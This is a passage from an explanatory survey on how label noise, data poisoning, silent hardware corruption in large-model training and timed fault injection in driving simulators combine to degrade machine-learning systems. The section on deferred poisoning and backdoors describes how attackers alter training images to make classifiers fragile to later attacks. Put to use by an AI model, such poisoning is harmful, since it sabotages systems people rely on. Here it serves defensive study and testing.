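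A smaller region C can reduce the number of examples needed. If a single ball covers a region containing a fifth of all inputs, then with the same η and δ as before, about 4,200 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%, however many dimensions the data have. Real pictures might also vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, which would lower N. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea against results for a CIFAR-10 network. With 10% label noise, an attack needed to change each pixel by 0.004 to reach 80% error, and with 70% noise it needed only 0.001. The theorem could explain this relationship only if CIFAR-10 pictures varied in fewer than two dimensions, which is unrealistic.

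A better proof along the same lines can't close the gap. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which the data is spread over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Random examples there lie so far apart that hardly any input is close to a mislabelled one, so a model can fit every wrong label and remain almost fully robust, even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Any stronger guarantee has to assume something about the data or about how the model learns.

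Their explanation for real networks is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A model could fit a wrong label by changing its answer only at that point, but a neural network tends to draw smoother boundaries and may change its answer over a much larger region.

They illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in a two-dimensional space. One kind of model changes its answer only at the mislabelled points, so few other inputs are close to an error. The other gives wrong answers throughout a T-shaped region at each mislabelled point. The stem of the T touches the line only at that point, but its wide head extends over many inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker can push any of these inputs off the line and into the head. The heads don't lower test accuracy, because no ordinary input lies there.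 A few wrong labels can therefore make a substantial share of inputs vulnerable.

The T-shapes are an illustration, and the researchers say they do not describe neural networks exactly. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the number of examples a network with one hidden layer needs grows only polynomially with the network's size and the number of input dimensions, which would be far fewer than the exponential numbers above.

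### What happens when networks learn wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a task with only two MNIST pictures, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to these pictures, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network until it made no training errors, where possible. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by up to 64/255 of its range.

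When the added noise was weak, the examples of each class were almost identical, so the network could not learn the wrong labels, and its error stayed low with and without the attack. With stronger noise, it could tell the examples apart and memorise all the labels. At one noise level, test error stayed close to zero across a range of mislabelling rates while error under attack rose sharply. The comparison between weak and stronger noise supports memorisation as the cause, because wrong labels did little harm when the network did not learn them.

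Two other results also suggest that wrong labels made the network easier to attack. In the network's internal representation, most successful adversarial pictures were close to mislabelled examples of the opposite class. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training steps, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160 steps, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. Stopping training early may therefore prevent some of this vulnerability.

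The researchers then trained a convolutional network on all of MNIST, with random labels for a varying share of the pictures. Error under attack again rose much faster than ordinary test error, and the results hardly varied between runs. This counts as a combined experiment because it measured clean and attacked accuracy with and without label noise. They published curves, not numerical tables, so any calculation of I from them would be approximate.

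The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that memorisation is not the source of adversarial vulnerability, because earlier work attributes the weakness to patterns that help a network classify but that an attacker can easily change. The survey did not test this inference, and both causes can operate in the same network. Sanyal and colleagues themselves write that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They found, for example, that a network trained on the 100 detailed categories of CIFAR-100 resisted attacks better than one trained on its broader categories, even when both were tested only on the broad categories.

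### Which wrong labels do the most harm

Many experiments use uniform noise, which means choosing the pictures to mislabel at random, but people make mistakes less evenly. Paleka and Sanyal compared the two patterns using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, with error rates of about 9% and 40%. They trained ResNet34 networks on the human labels, on labels with uniform noise at the same rates, and on the original labels, each time until the networks fitted every label.

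On both datasets, uniform label noise made the networks easier to attack than human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had learned the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Experiments with random label flips may therefore greatly overstate how much ordinary annotation errors help adversarial attacks.

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to people's tendency to mislabel unusual examples, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of a dataset shows 10 common scenes and the other half shows 10,000 rare ones, all equally frequent within their half. If 10 wrong labels fall in 10 different common scenes, and each makes its whole scene vulnerable, half of all inputs become vulnerable. The same 10 labels in 10 different rare scenes would affect only 0.05% of inputs. In support of this explanation, they found that pictures people had mislabelled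 in CIFAR-10 scored higher than average on a measure of how unusual a training example is.

Adversarial error averaged over all pictures can hide a serious problem. For example, if annotators repeatedly mislabel an unusual road sign, attacks on that sign may become much easier while the average barely changes.

An attacker who plants wrong labels can place them where they threaten the most inputs. Paleka and Sanyal concluded that uniform noise at the same mislabelling rate is nearly as harmful. Their theorem guarantees that uniform noise produces at least half the poisoner's adversarial risk, provided that the later attack can be twice as large and the training set is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor, so "nearly" is generous for datasets of ordinary size. Suppose a poisoner made 80% of inputs vulnerable with 500 wrong labels among 10,000 examples. To guarantee a risk of 40% from uniform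 noise with 99% probability, the formal version of the theorem would need about 270,000 examples, some 13,500 of them mislabelled. The 40% is a lower limit, so the actual risk could be higher.

### Does adversarial training prevent the damage?

Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to memorise because it teaches the network to give the same answer throughout a small area around each training picture. In the one-dimensional example, each mislabelled point has about 20 correctly labelled neighbours within a distance of 1. If the network has to give the right answer throughout the area around each neighbour, little room remains around the mislabelled point for a wrong answer.

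Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, observed this smoothing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped. After 100 passes through the data, ordinary training had fitted the wrong and correct labels equally well, but adversarial training had fitted the wrong ones much less well. On MNIST, adversarial training with wrong labels was about as accurate on clean test pictures as training without label noise. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels still did some harm. Most of these comparisons measured accuracy on clean pictures, so they show less memorisation but do not directly measure how much easier the wrong labels made an attack.

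The protection is also incomplete. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training pictures and trained one network adversarially. It failed to fit 994 of these labels, which they present as evidence that robust training avoids memorising noise. But 15% of the standard 60,000 training pictures is 9,000, and about 8,100 of those labels would be wrong, since a random choice among ten digits is right one time in ten. The network must therefore have learned roughly seven-eighths of the wrong labels.

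The effect of label errors also depends on the training method. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) trained networks on completely random labels. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent failed to fit them, while TRADES, the method that Duddu and colleagues had used, reached nearly 100% training accuracy. The two methods behave similarly when the labels are right, so a team can't assume that every form of adversarial training will avoid fitting wrong labels.

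Adversarial training may itself create label noise. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), the usual practice of giving an altered picture the label of its original produces hidden labelling errors, because the alteration can change which label fits best. *NoiLIn* (2021), however, presents noisy labels as a way to improve adversarial training. Noise added as part of a training method may not have the same effect as mistakes already in the dataset.

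However, ignoring unusual labels can reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also failed to learn some rare pictures with correct labels, and then misclassified similar test pictures. As they increased the strength of the attacks used in training, the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on clean test pictures fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. They attribute part of this drop to the rare pictures the networks failed to learn.

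### Poisoning that prepares a later attack

A poisoner can weaken a network without changing any labels. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) altered training pictures by at most 3/255 per pixel, aiming to produce a network that works normally until someone attacks it. The poisoner needs access to the training pictures but not to the network that will learn from them.

The method increases the curvature of the network's loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. If the loss has no slope in any direction at a training picture, a small change of size h to the picture raises the loss by about half the curvature times h². A change of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and by about 1 if it is 200. Two networks with these curvatures can fit the original picture equally well, but the second is far more sensitive to changes in it.

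To produce this sensitivity, He and colleagues trained a network on the original and altered pictures, adjusted the alterations to keep the loss low while increasing its curvature, and repeated both steps. New networks trained on the altered pictures also became more sensitive, even when their design differed from that of the network used to prepare the pictures.

The study contains all four cells. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the 3/255 poisoning and a projected gradient descent attack, with I in percentage points. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

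| Data and network | Neither | Poisoning alone | Attack alone | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89 | 75 | 71 | 21 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 81 | 76 | 65 | 32 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 78 | 73 | 63 | 37 | 21 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95 | 88 | 88 | 53 | 28 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 94 | 89 | 83 | 61 | 17 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 92 | 88 | 81 | 55 | 22 |

All six interactions are large and positive. Random noise in the test pictures had a similar effect. With Gaussian noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% for the clean VGG16 network and 45% for the poisoned one, which gives an interaction of 21 points. As with the JV3 approximate multiplier, the poisoned network is fragile in general, so fog or poor light could reduce its accuracy even without an attacker.

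The poisoning lowered the VGG16 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 percentage points even before an attack, so it was less well hidden than He and colleagues claim when they describe this accuracy as almost unchanged. Their claim fits TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, much better. A ResNet18 network kept its accuracy of 72% on that dataset, while DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful alteration, needed a change only about a third as large as before the poisoning.

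The attacker also had to alter a large share of the data. Altering 20% of the CIFAR-10 images had no consistent effect on the VGG16 network. At 40%, accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, while successful attacks needed changes 24% to 39% smaller. He et al. report no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences between these results may be due to chance.

Ordinary backdoors can also make a network easier to attack in other ways. In 14 of 15 comparisons by He et al., successful attacks needed smaller changes to the input on networks with planted backdoors or a related form of poisoning than on the clean network, although the paper states that backdoors do not make networks more vulnerable to other attacks. The reductions were mostly smaller than those from deferred poisoning.

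Adversarial training did little against this poisoning. The fast gradient sign method had to change a picture by an average of 1.86% of its size to fool the clean VGG16 network, but only 0.58% to fool the poisoned one. Adversarial training on the poisoned pictures raised the required change only to 0.71%. A training method that directly reduced the curvature raised it to 1.72%, but He and colleagues designed this defence knowing how their own attack worked.

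Other poisoning targets adversarial training itself. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) used it to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under attack from 51.71% to 0.57% on CIFAR-10, and from 56.88% to 0.46% on SVHN. Calculating I also requires the accuracies on clean pictures. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) studied a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer and certifies how large a change it can withstand. Poisoned training data moved the decision boundary closer to clean test pictures of the class the attacker had targeted, which reduced the size of the change that the defence could certify for those pictures.

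### Testing before and after label cleaning

A tester can measure the harm by training one network on the original labels and another of the same kind on cleaned labels, then comparing their accuracy on clean and attacked pictures. I is the improvement in accuracy under attack minus the improvement on clean pictures. In a case like the one-dimensional example, a tester who looked only at test accuracy would miss nearly all of the benefit of cleaning the labels.

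As with hardware faults, the tester should prepare a separate attack on each network, use several attack strengths and repeat the training several times. It also helps to check how many of the wrong labels the first network learned, because if it learned hardly any, memorisation can't explain much of its weakness. If the team deletes mislabelled examples instead of correcting them, the tester can train a third network after deleting the same number of random examples, to see how much of the change comes from having less data.

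Automatic cleaning can remove correctly labelled examples from the training data. Zhu and colleagues found that in an adversarially trained network, an attack usually needs fewer steps to change the answer for a mislabelled picture than for a correctly labelled one, so the number of steps can help find labelling mistakes. Rare pictures with correct labels also need few steps, so someone should inspect the flagged pictures before deleting them. The tester should also report adversarial error separately for rare but important categories.

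The test labels need checking as well, since *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) found wrong labels in the test sets of widely used datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a test picture has the wrong label, the test counts a correct answer as an error. The tester should correct these labels first and use the same test set for both networks.

Label cleaning can't remove deferred poisoning, because the poisoned pictures already have the right labels. The tester can look for it by training a second network on pictures from a trusted source and comparing how the two networks perform under attack and under random noise.

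## Hardware faults and bad data in the same training run

People make most labelling mistakes, but a faulty processor can also damage a dataset before training starts, or miscalculate during training. Bad data and bad arithmetic are hard to tell apart because both can cause a sudden jump in the training loss. There is little evidence on how they combine, and it consists of incident reports and experiments that trained models with ordinary data on faulty or deliberately disturbed hardware.

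### How a miscalculation becomes a data error

In the best-documented case, a processor at Facebook reported a size of zero for valid files. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues traced the error to a single core in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Facebook stored files in compressed form and decompressed them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the result was zero. The calculation raised a number to a power, which the faulty core sometimes did incorrectly. As a result, valid files never reached the output database, and the application that needed them failed.

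Whether the core made a mistake depended on the numbers it received. The table shows some of its results, with fractions dropped:

| Calculation | Correct result | Result on the faulty processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |

The core made the same error whenever it received the same number. The failures looked random only because the software spread its work over many cores and machines. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. Once engineers ran the work as a single thread, the error recurred consistently on that core. To find the faulty instruction, they still had to reduce 430,000 lines of low-level code to 60.

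Dixit and colleagues do not say that the missing files were training data, so the consequences for machine learning have to be inferred. Suppose 1,000 cores prepare a million training files, and one core drops 5% of the files it handles. The dataset loses 50 files, or 0.005%. A random loss of that size would hardly matter, but whether this fault drops a file depends on the file's size. If the files of one rare category have similar sizes and all go to the faulty core, most of that category could disappear. A wrong nonzero size may be harder to notice. Dixit and colleagues warn that it can cut a file short, and the shortened file would stay in the training set.

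A hardware fault can also alter data after training has begun. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an incident at ByteDance. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. A defective GPU made an error in the step that keeps these numbers within the range of the model's vocabulary. One result fell outside that range, and the program crashed. If the wrong number had been valid, the model would have trained on the wrong token without any warning.

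### Rates in large training runs

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs and attributed six unplanned interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Ma and colleagues cite both figures from the companies' 2024 reports. Meta's figure is equivalent to one interruption every nine days, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. It includes only corruption that stopped the run and that engineers traced to its cause, so the true rate must be higher.

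Zheng and colleagues report 40 incidents in ByteDance's production training but not the number of GPU-hours, so their count can't be converted to a rate. On each known defective GPU, they repeated the exact work that had raised the alarm. The share of repetitions with a wrong result ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in 100 million on others. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

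Testing new hardware is not enough, because only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs went into service, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 35 million GPU-hours and proposes checking for corruption during training. It argues that existing methods either slow training too much or detect corruption too inaccurately.

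### Why similar faults do different amounts of damage

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples and the computer calculates the loss. In the backward pass, the computer calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the loss. A program called the optimizer then updates the weights, usually by combining the new gradient with a running average of earlier ones, called momentum.

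Ma and colleagues studied real defects. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy machine that ran identical training. They had first confirmed that all the healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect. They examined the effects at three levels:

1. **Parts of the model.** They compared the results of each major part and replaced the faulty machine's results with the correct ones before continuing. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the numbers in one kind of calculation were wrong. On another, it was about one in 135 trillion. Three machines made no mistakes in this test.
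2. **Single training steps.** They let errors build up within a step, compared the gradients, and then restored the correct weights. The error in the gradient was never larger than 5.1% of the gradient itself.
3. **Longer training.** They stopped correcting the faulty machines. The loss stayed almost identical to that of the healthy machines while the weights drifted steadily away.

One machine made no mistakes for the first 450 steps of the longer test, but then its weights quickly began to drift too. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, although some made far more mistakes than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss determines how fast the paths separate. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* likewise found that the damage on real faulty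 hardware correlated strongly with how stable the training was.

A different path is not necessarily a worse one. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on three of them for two of the faulty machines:

| Machine | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90.79 | 37.22 | 83.80 |
| Healthy, with the examples in another order | 89.50 | 38.83 | 86.30 |
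| Node 11 | 90.61 | 36.82 | 87.10 |
| Node 6 | 0.00 | 36.92 | 84.70 |

A machine's error rate does not reliably predict the damage it will do. Node 11 made the most errors in the first test, but its models were about as good as those from the healthy machine. Node 6 made only about two errors per billion numbers, yet it ruined the CosmosQA model. The loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, which left no time to recover. On other faulty machines, the loss jumped earlier and the final models were fine. Node 6 did no visible harm on the other two datasets.

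#### Timing and number format

*LLM-PRISM* covers many more faults than Ma and colleagues could, but simulates them. The researchers, from the University of Rochester, NVIDIA and Duke University, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs during 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 language models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

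Most runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity of 28.54. Faults in up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect, but rates of 5% or more could cause damage. When every step had a fault, the median run in one number format reached 28.58, but the worst 5% of runs reached 192 or more. An average would hide this risk, as it could with the stuck weights in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment.

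Faults that began earlier did more damage. *LLM-PRISM* attributes this to the model being less stable early in training, but a permanent fault that starts earlier can also affect more training steps. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Its result is compatible with Node 6, where a brief disturbance did the most harm because it came late.

The number format also mattered. For the smaller model, the outcomes in per cent were:

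| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more | Training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 |

*LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because the runs that finished had similar perplexities. Counting the failed runs as well reverses the ranking, because the faults harmed 42% of FP8 runs and 28% of FP16 runs. An operator may still prefer FP8, since a run that stops is easier to notice than a slightly worse model.

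#### Averaging and clipping the gradient

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, seem to contradict *LLM-PRISM*. They imitated intermittent faults by flipping single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training language models on one GPU. Faults in the backward pass did much more lasting harm than those in the forward pass, which did little. In *LLM-PRISM*, forward-pass faults were among the most harmful, while faults in the weight gradients, which are computed in the backward pass, did little harm.

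The size of the faults may explain part of the difference. *LLM-PRISM* used patterns that could corrupt a whole patch or row of numbers, while Altenbernd and colleagues changed one bit at a time. The number of GPUs also matters, because a large run splits each batch across GPUs and averages their gradients, which dilutes an error on one of them. The software then applies gradient clipping, which shrinks the average gradient if its length exceeds a limit.

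Suppose 15 healthy GPUs each produce a gradient of length 1 in the right direction, one faulty GPU produces a gradient at right angles to it, and the limit is 1:

| Length of the faulty gradient | Average: right direction | Average: wrong direction | After clipping: right direction | After clipping: wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| 1,600 | 0.94 | 100 | 0.009 | 1.0 |
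| Too large to represent | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Averaging makes the small error almost harmless. With the large error, clipping limits the size of the update, but nearly all of it goes in the wrong direction. In the last case, the software divides by infinity, and the whole gradient becomes zero. The optimizer continues on momentum alone, and the model learns nothing from that batch, including the good data that healthy GPUs processed correctly. Altenbernd and colleagues observed this effect on a single GPU and warn that in a large run it could waste the work of thousands of GPUs.

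The damage also depends on how often faults occur. In a small model that Altenbernd and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, the final loss was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step in ten, 4.33 with faults in one in a hundred, and 4.30 with faults in one in a thousand, which was the same as without faults.

#### Damage that fades and damage that lasts

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a language model are most vulnerable to transient faults. Language models use attention to determine how much each token draws on the others. The model calculates a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. The match between query and key determines a token's weight, and the value is the content it contributes.

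The researchers trained two models with about 130 million weights each. In 1% of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in one part of the model. They measured the largest increase in the loss and the increase that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between runs without faults.

In the forward pass, faults in the values, the attention output and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token after attention, caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Faults in queries and keys caused smaller jumps but left the most lasting damage. An example shows why the loss may not reveal these query and key faults. Suppose a token draws on two others with values of 10 and 20 and match scores of 2 and 1. Softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into weights, gives them weights of 73% and 27%.

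| Fault | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% and 27% | 12.7 |
| A wrong key raises the second score from 1 to 5 | 5% and 95% | 19.5 |
| A flipped bit multiplies the second value by 256 | 73% and 27% | about 1,385 |

The wrong key makes the model draw on the wrong token, but the result looks normal because it still lies between 10 and 20, whereas the wrong value produces an obviously abnormal number. Xia and colleagues suggest that the misdirected attention influences later weight updates, but that the effect of abnormal values shrinks through normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, and through later fault-free updates.

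The pattern held when the layer, the fault rate or the share of corrupted numbers changed. "Lasting" here means that the damage remained at the end of a test that continued training for fewer than 1,000 steps. The experiment does not show whether the damage would persist through the rest of a long training run.

### Bad data or a bad machine?

The loss can jump even if both the hardware and the data are sound. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *PaLM*, their paper on training a large Google language model. They returned to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches. The loss did not jump again at the same point. It also did not jump when they trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint, so they concluded that the jumps required a particular combination of data and model state.

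In terms of the four-cell test, this is nearly pure interaction, because neither the batches nor the state of the model did visible harm without the other. It also suggests how a hardware fault could cause a jump long after the fault occurs. Ma and colleagues showed that faults can change the weights while the loss looks normal. A batch harmless to the original model might then destabilise the changed one. This is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested it.

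The replay from a different checkpoint can't by itself rule out a hardware fault, because a transient fault would be absent from the second run too. Zheng and colleagues describe a hardware fault at ByteDance. Engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in the first two runs, but not in the third and fourth, then jumped again in several later runs at different steps. A software bug would normally recur at the same point, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines out of service to look for a defective GPU.

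#### What each replay can reveal

A team can change the machines and the checkpoint one at a time. The table shows the expected results if the replacement machines are healthy and training is deterministic, meaning that healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers each time. These results are inferred from the mechanisms above rather than from an experiment that tried every case.

| Cause of the jump | Same checkpoint and batches, same machines | Same checkpoint and batches, other machines | Same batches, different checkpoint, other machines |
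|---|---|---|---|
| Batches that disturb the model in any state | Jump | Jump | Jump |
| Harmless batches and an unstable model | Jump | Jump | No jump |
| Permanent fault that certain numbers trigger | Jump | No jump | No jump |
| Intermittent fault | Sometimes a jump | No jump | No jump |
| Earlier fault that damaged the stored data | Jump | Jump | Jump |
| Earlier fault that damaged the checkpoint | Jump | Jump | No jump |

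A permanent fault like the one at Facebook gives the same wrong answer each time, so the team has to repeat the run on other machines to expose it. However, no replay in the table distinguishes ordinary bad data from data that a processor damaged earlier, or an unstable model from a damaged checkpoint. To check the data, the team has to prepare the batches again from the original files on another machine and compare the results. To test the checkpoint, it has to retrain from an older one on other machines and compare the weights.

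#### Skip, roll back, replay or replace

Skipping the batches is the quickest response to a jump in the loss, but it provides the least information about the cause. If the jump disappears, the batches may have been bad, the model may have been unstable when it trained on them, or an intermittent hardware fault may not have recurred. Skipping batches also leaves any defective GPU in use. If the loss jumps again on different data, bad batches become a less likely explanation.

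Rolling back one step and repeating it takes little time if the team notices the problem at once. Altenbernd and colleagues did this whenever the weights changed by an unusual amount. Bad data should produce the same change again, while a passing fault should not. After 10,000 steps, their smallest model had a loss of 3.61 with uncorrected faults and 3.50 when the software repeated suspicious steps, the same as without faults. Monitoring slowed training by about 1%. However, the researchers switched off the faults during each repetition. On a real defective GPU, the repeated step could go wrong too, so running it on another machine would be safer.

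This approach depends on noticing the fault, and the loss is a poor way to detect it. In a test by Xia and colleagues, each fault corrupted ten numbers in a one-billion-weight model. The faults raised the final loss by 0.0172, and an alarm based on jumps in the loss did not reduce this increase. The method of Altenbernd and colleagues reduced it to 0.0108.

A full replay on other machines is the clearest test, but it requires deterministic training. Zheng and colleagues found that without it, a change in the network connections between GPUs could alter the loss, because the software added numbers in a different order and rounding made the totals differ. Moving to a smaller cluster altered the loss by more than a defective GPU did. ByteDance made its training deterministic with a slowdown of less than 0.01% and reports that this cut debugging time by 70%.

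With deterministic training, ByteDance can give two groups of GPUs the same batches and compare short fingerprints of their results. A mismatch narrows the search to a small group, so engineers can remove that group and resume training within an hour while they look for the defective GPU. Comparing more of the calculation would locate the fault more precisely but can also hide it. Zheng and colleagues found that detailed monitoring lowered the error rates of two defective GPUs. Similarly, one machine tested by Ma and colleagues rarely made mistakes when they checked each part of the model, but made them in every step when they compared results only once per step.

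Replacing a machine without a replay is a gamble if the fault is rare, since the jumps may stop for a while by chance. Clean replays on a suspect machine have the same weakness. If a fault appears in a share p of replays, the chance of n clean replays in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce this chance to 5%, a team needs roughly 3/p replays when p is small:

| Share of replays in which the fault appears | Clean replays needed |
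|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| One in 100 million | about 300 million |

When training is deterministic, a single mismatch between a step and its replay is strong evidence of a hardware fault, but a match is only weak evidence that the hardware is sound, because a faulty GPU can go many steps without a visible error. Zheng and colleagues estimate that using software replay alone to find a GPU with visible errors in 0.01% of steps would take almost three times as much computing as the whole training run. Their system uses replays to identify suspect hardware, then tests it outside the training run.

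### The experiment that is missing

None of the four experimental studies of training discussed here (Ma and colleagues, Altenbernd and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and *LLM-PRISM*) corrupted both the calculation and the training data. Xia and colleagues state that they left the stored data unchanged. *LLM-PRISM* used a single dataset so that differences between datasets would not affect its results, and allowed only one hardware defect at a time. These studies therefore give no value of I for a hardware fault combined with bad data.

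The closest evidence comes from Node 6, a defective machine that ruined a model on one dataset and did no visible harm on two others. The damage from a defective machine can therefore vary between training tasks. But the datasets differed in many ways, and Ma and colleagues did not corrupt any of them. They also report only one result per machine and dataset, so the timing of the fault may have been chance.

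Hardware faults and bad data could plausibly either amplify or offset each other. Bad data could trigger a hardware fault more often. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs made mistakes only when its inputs fell within certain ranges, and a corrupted record could move the inputs into such a range. Bad data could also make training less stable, so that the same error does more damage. But a fault that makes the gradient infinite would erase the effect of that batch, which is useful if the batch contains wrong labels. Clipping could also make two disturbances in the same step less harmful together than the sum of their separate effects, because it limits the size of the update whatever the cause.

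To test whether bad data and a hardware fault do more or less harm together than the sum of their separate effects, researchers could train a model with neither, with each alone and with both, repeating each condition from several random starting points. They should record the model's final quality and the number of hardware errors in each condition. If bad data doubles the number of errors, filtering out extreme values may be the remedy. If the number stays the same but each error does more harm, making training more stable would help more.

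The test can detect the first of these effects only if the data can affect how often faults occur. *LLM-PRISM* activates its simulated faults at random, at a rate that does not depend on the data, so corrupted records cannot trigger more of them. The test therefore needs either GPUs with real defects or simulated faults that occur only when the numbers fall within a chosen range.

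## Faults that become dangerous only in certain driving situations

A wrong throttle command may be harmless on an empty motorway but cause a crash just after another car has pulled in ahead. The driving situation, though not itself a fault, determines how much room the car has to recover, much as a picture's margin determines whether a flipped bit changes a classifier's answer. Automated vehicles are well suited to studying this because researchers can test the whole system in a simulator and investigators have published detailed accounts of accidents.

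### Choosing the moment to inject a fault

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool called DriveFI to search for the moments at which a fault matters. They ran it in simulation on two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.0. Their measure of safety is:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. The car is safe while δ is positive. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

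In one of their examples, a car is travelling on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (75 mph) when another car changes lanes in front of it, and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², a value assumed here for illustration, it needs about 112 metres to stop. Gaining 0.3 metres per second adds 2 metres to that distance, which uses up the room left after the lane change. Before the lane change, the car would have had to gain about 2.9 metres per second to use up the 20 metres it had.

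Simulating every fault at every moment takes too long. For Apollo, the researchers defined 41 types of fault, each of which sets one output of one software module to a wrong value for a single camera frame. A driving scenario has 2,400 frames and therefore 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days, and there were three scenarios. DriveFI shortens the search with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probable value of each quantity depends on the others:

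1. The network learns from simulated drives, with and without random faults, how the car's sensor readings, software outputs and motion at one moment affect those at the next.
2. For each frame of a fault-free drive, DriveFI replaces one value in the network with a faulty one and predicts the car's next speed, heading and steering angle.
3. It calculates the new stopping distance and keeps the fault if δ falls to zero or below.
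4. The simulator then runs only the faults that DriveFI kept.

The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) led to a hazard, which meant coming within a metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. The median closest distance was 0.32 metres, so the hazards may include near misses as well as collisions. The researchers did not simulate the faults that the network rejected, so the number of dangerous faults it missed is unknown.

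All the critical faults fell within 68 of the 7,200 frames. One scenario had no critical faults because the other vehicles stayed in another lane. In the other two scenarios, faults were dangerous when the software first detected a pedestrian and when the car started to brake. Losing the lane markings was also dangerous on a bend with no car ahead to follow.

By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. The two results are not fully comparable, because many of the random tests flipped bits in a graphics processor, while DriveFI set whole outputs to extreme values. The 460 hazards are about one in 640 of the faults on DriveFI's list, so about 1,900 random draws from that list would have a 95% chance of including at least one hazard. Finding no hazards in 2,400 random bit flips is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 800.

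Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speedup, but they compare searching all three scenarios with exhaustively testing only one, and they leave out the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. Correcting for both lowers the speedup to about 760-fold, which still cuts testing from five years to two and a half days.

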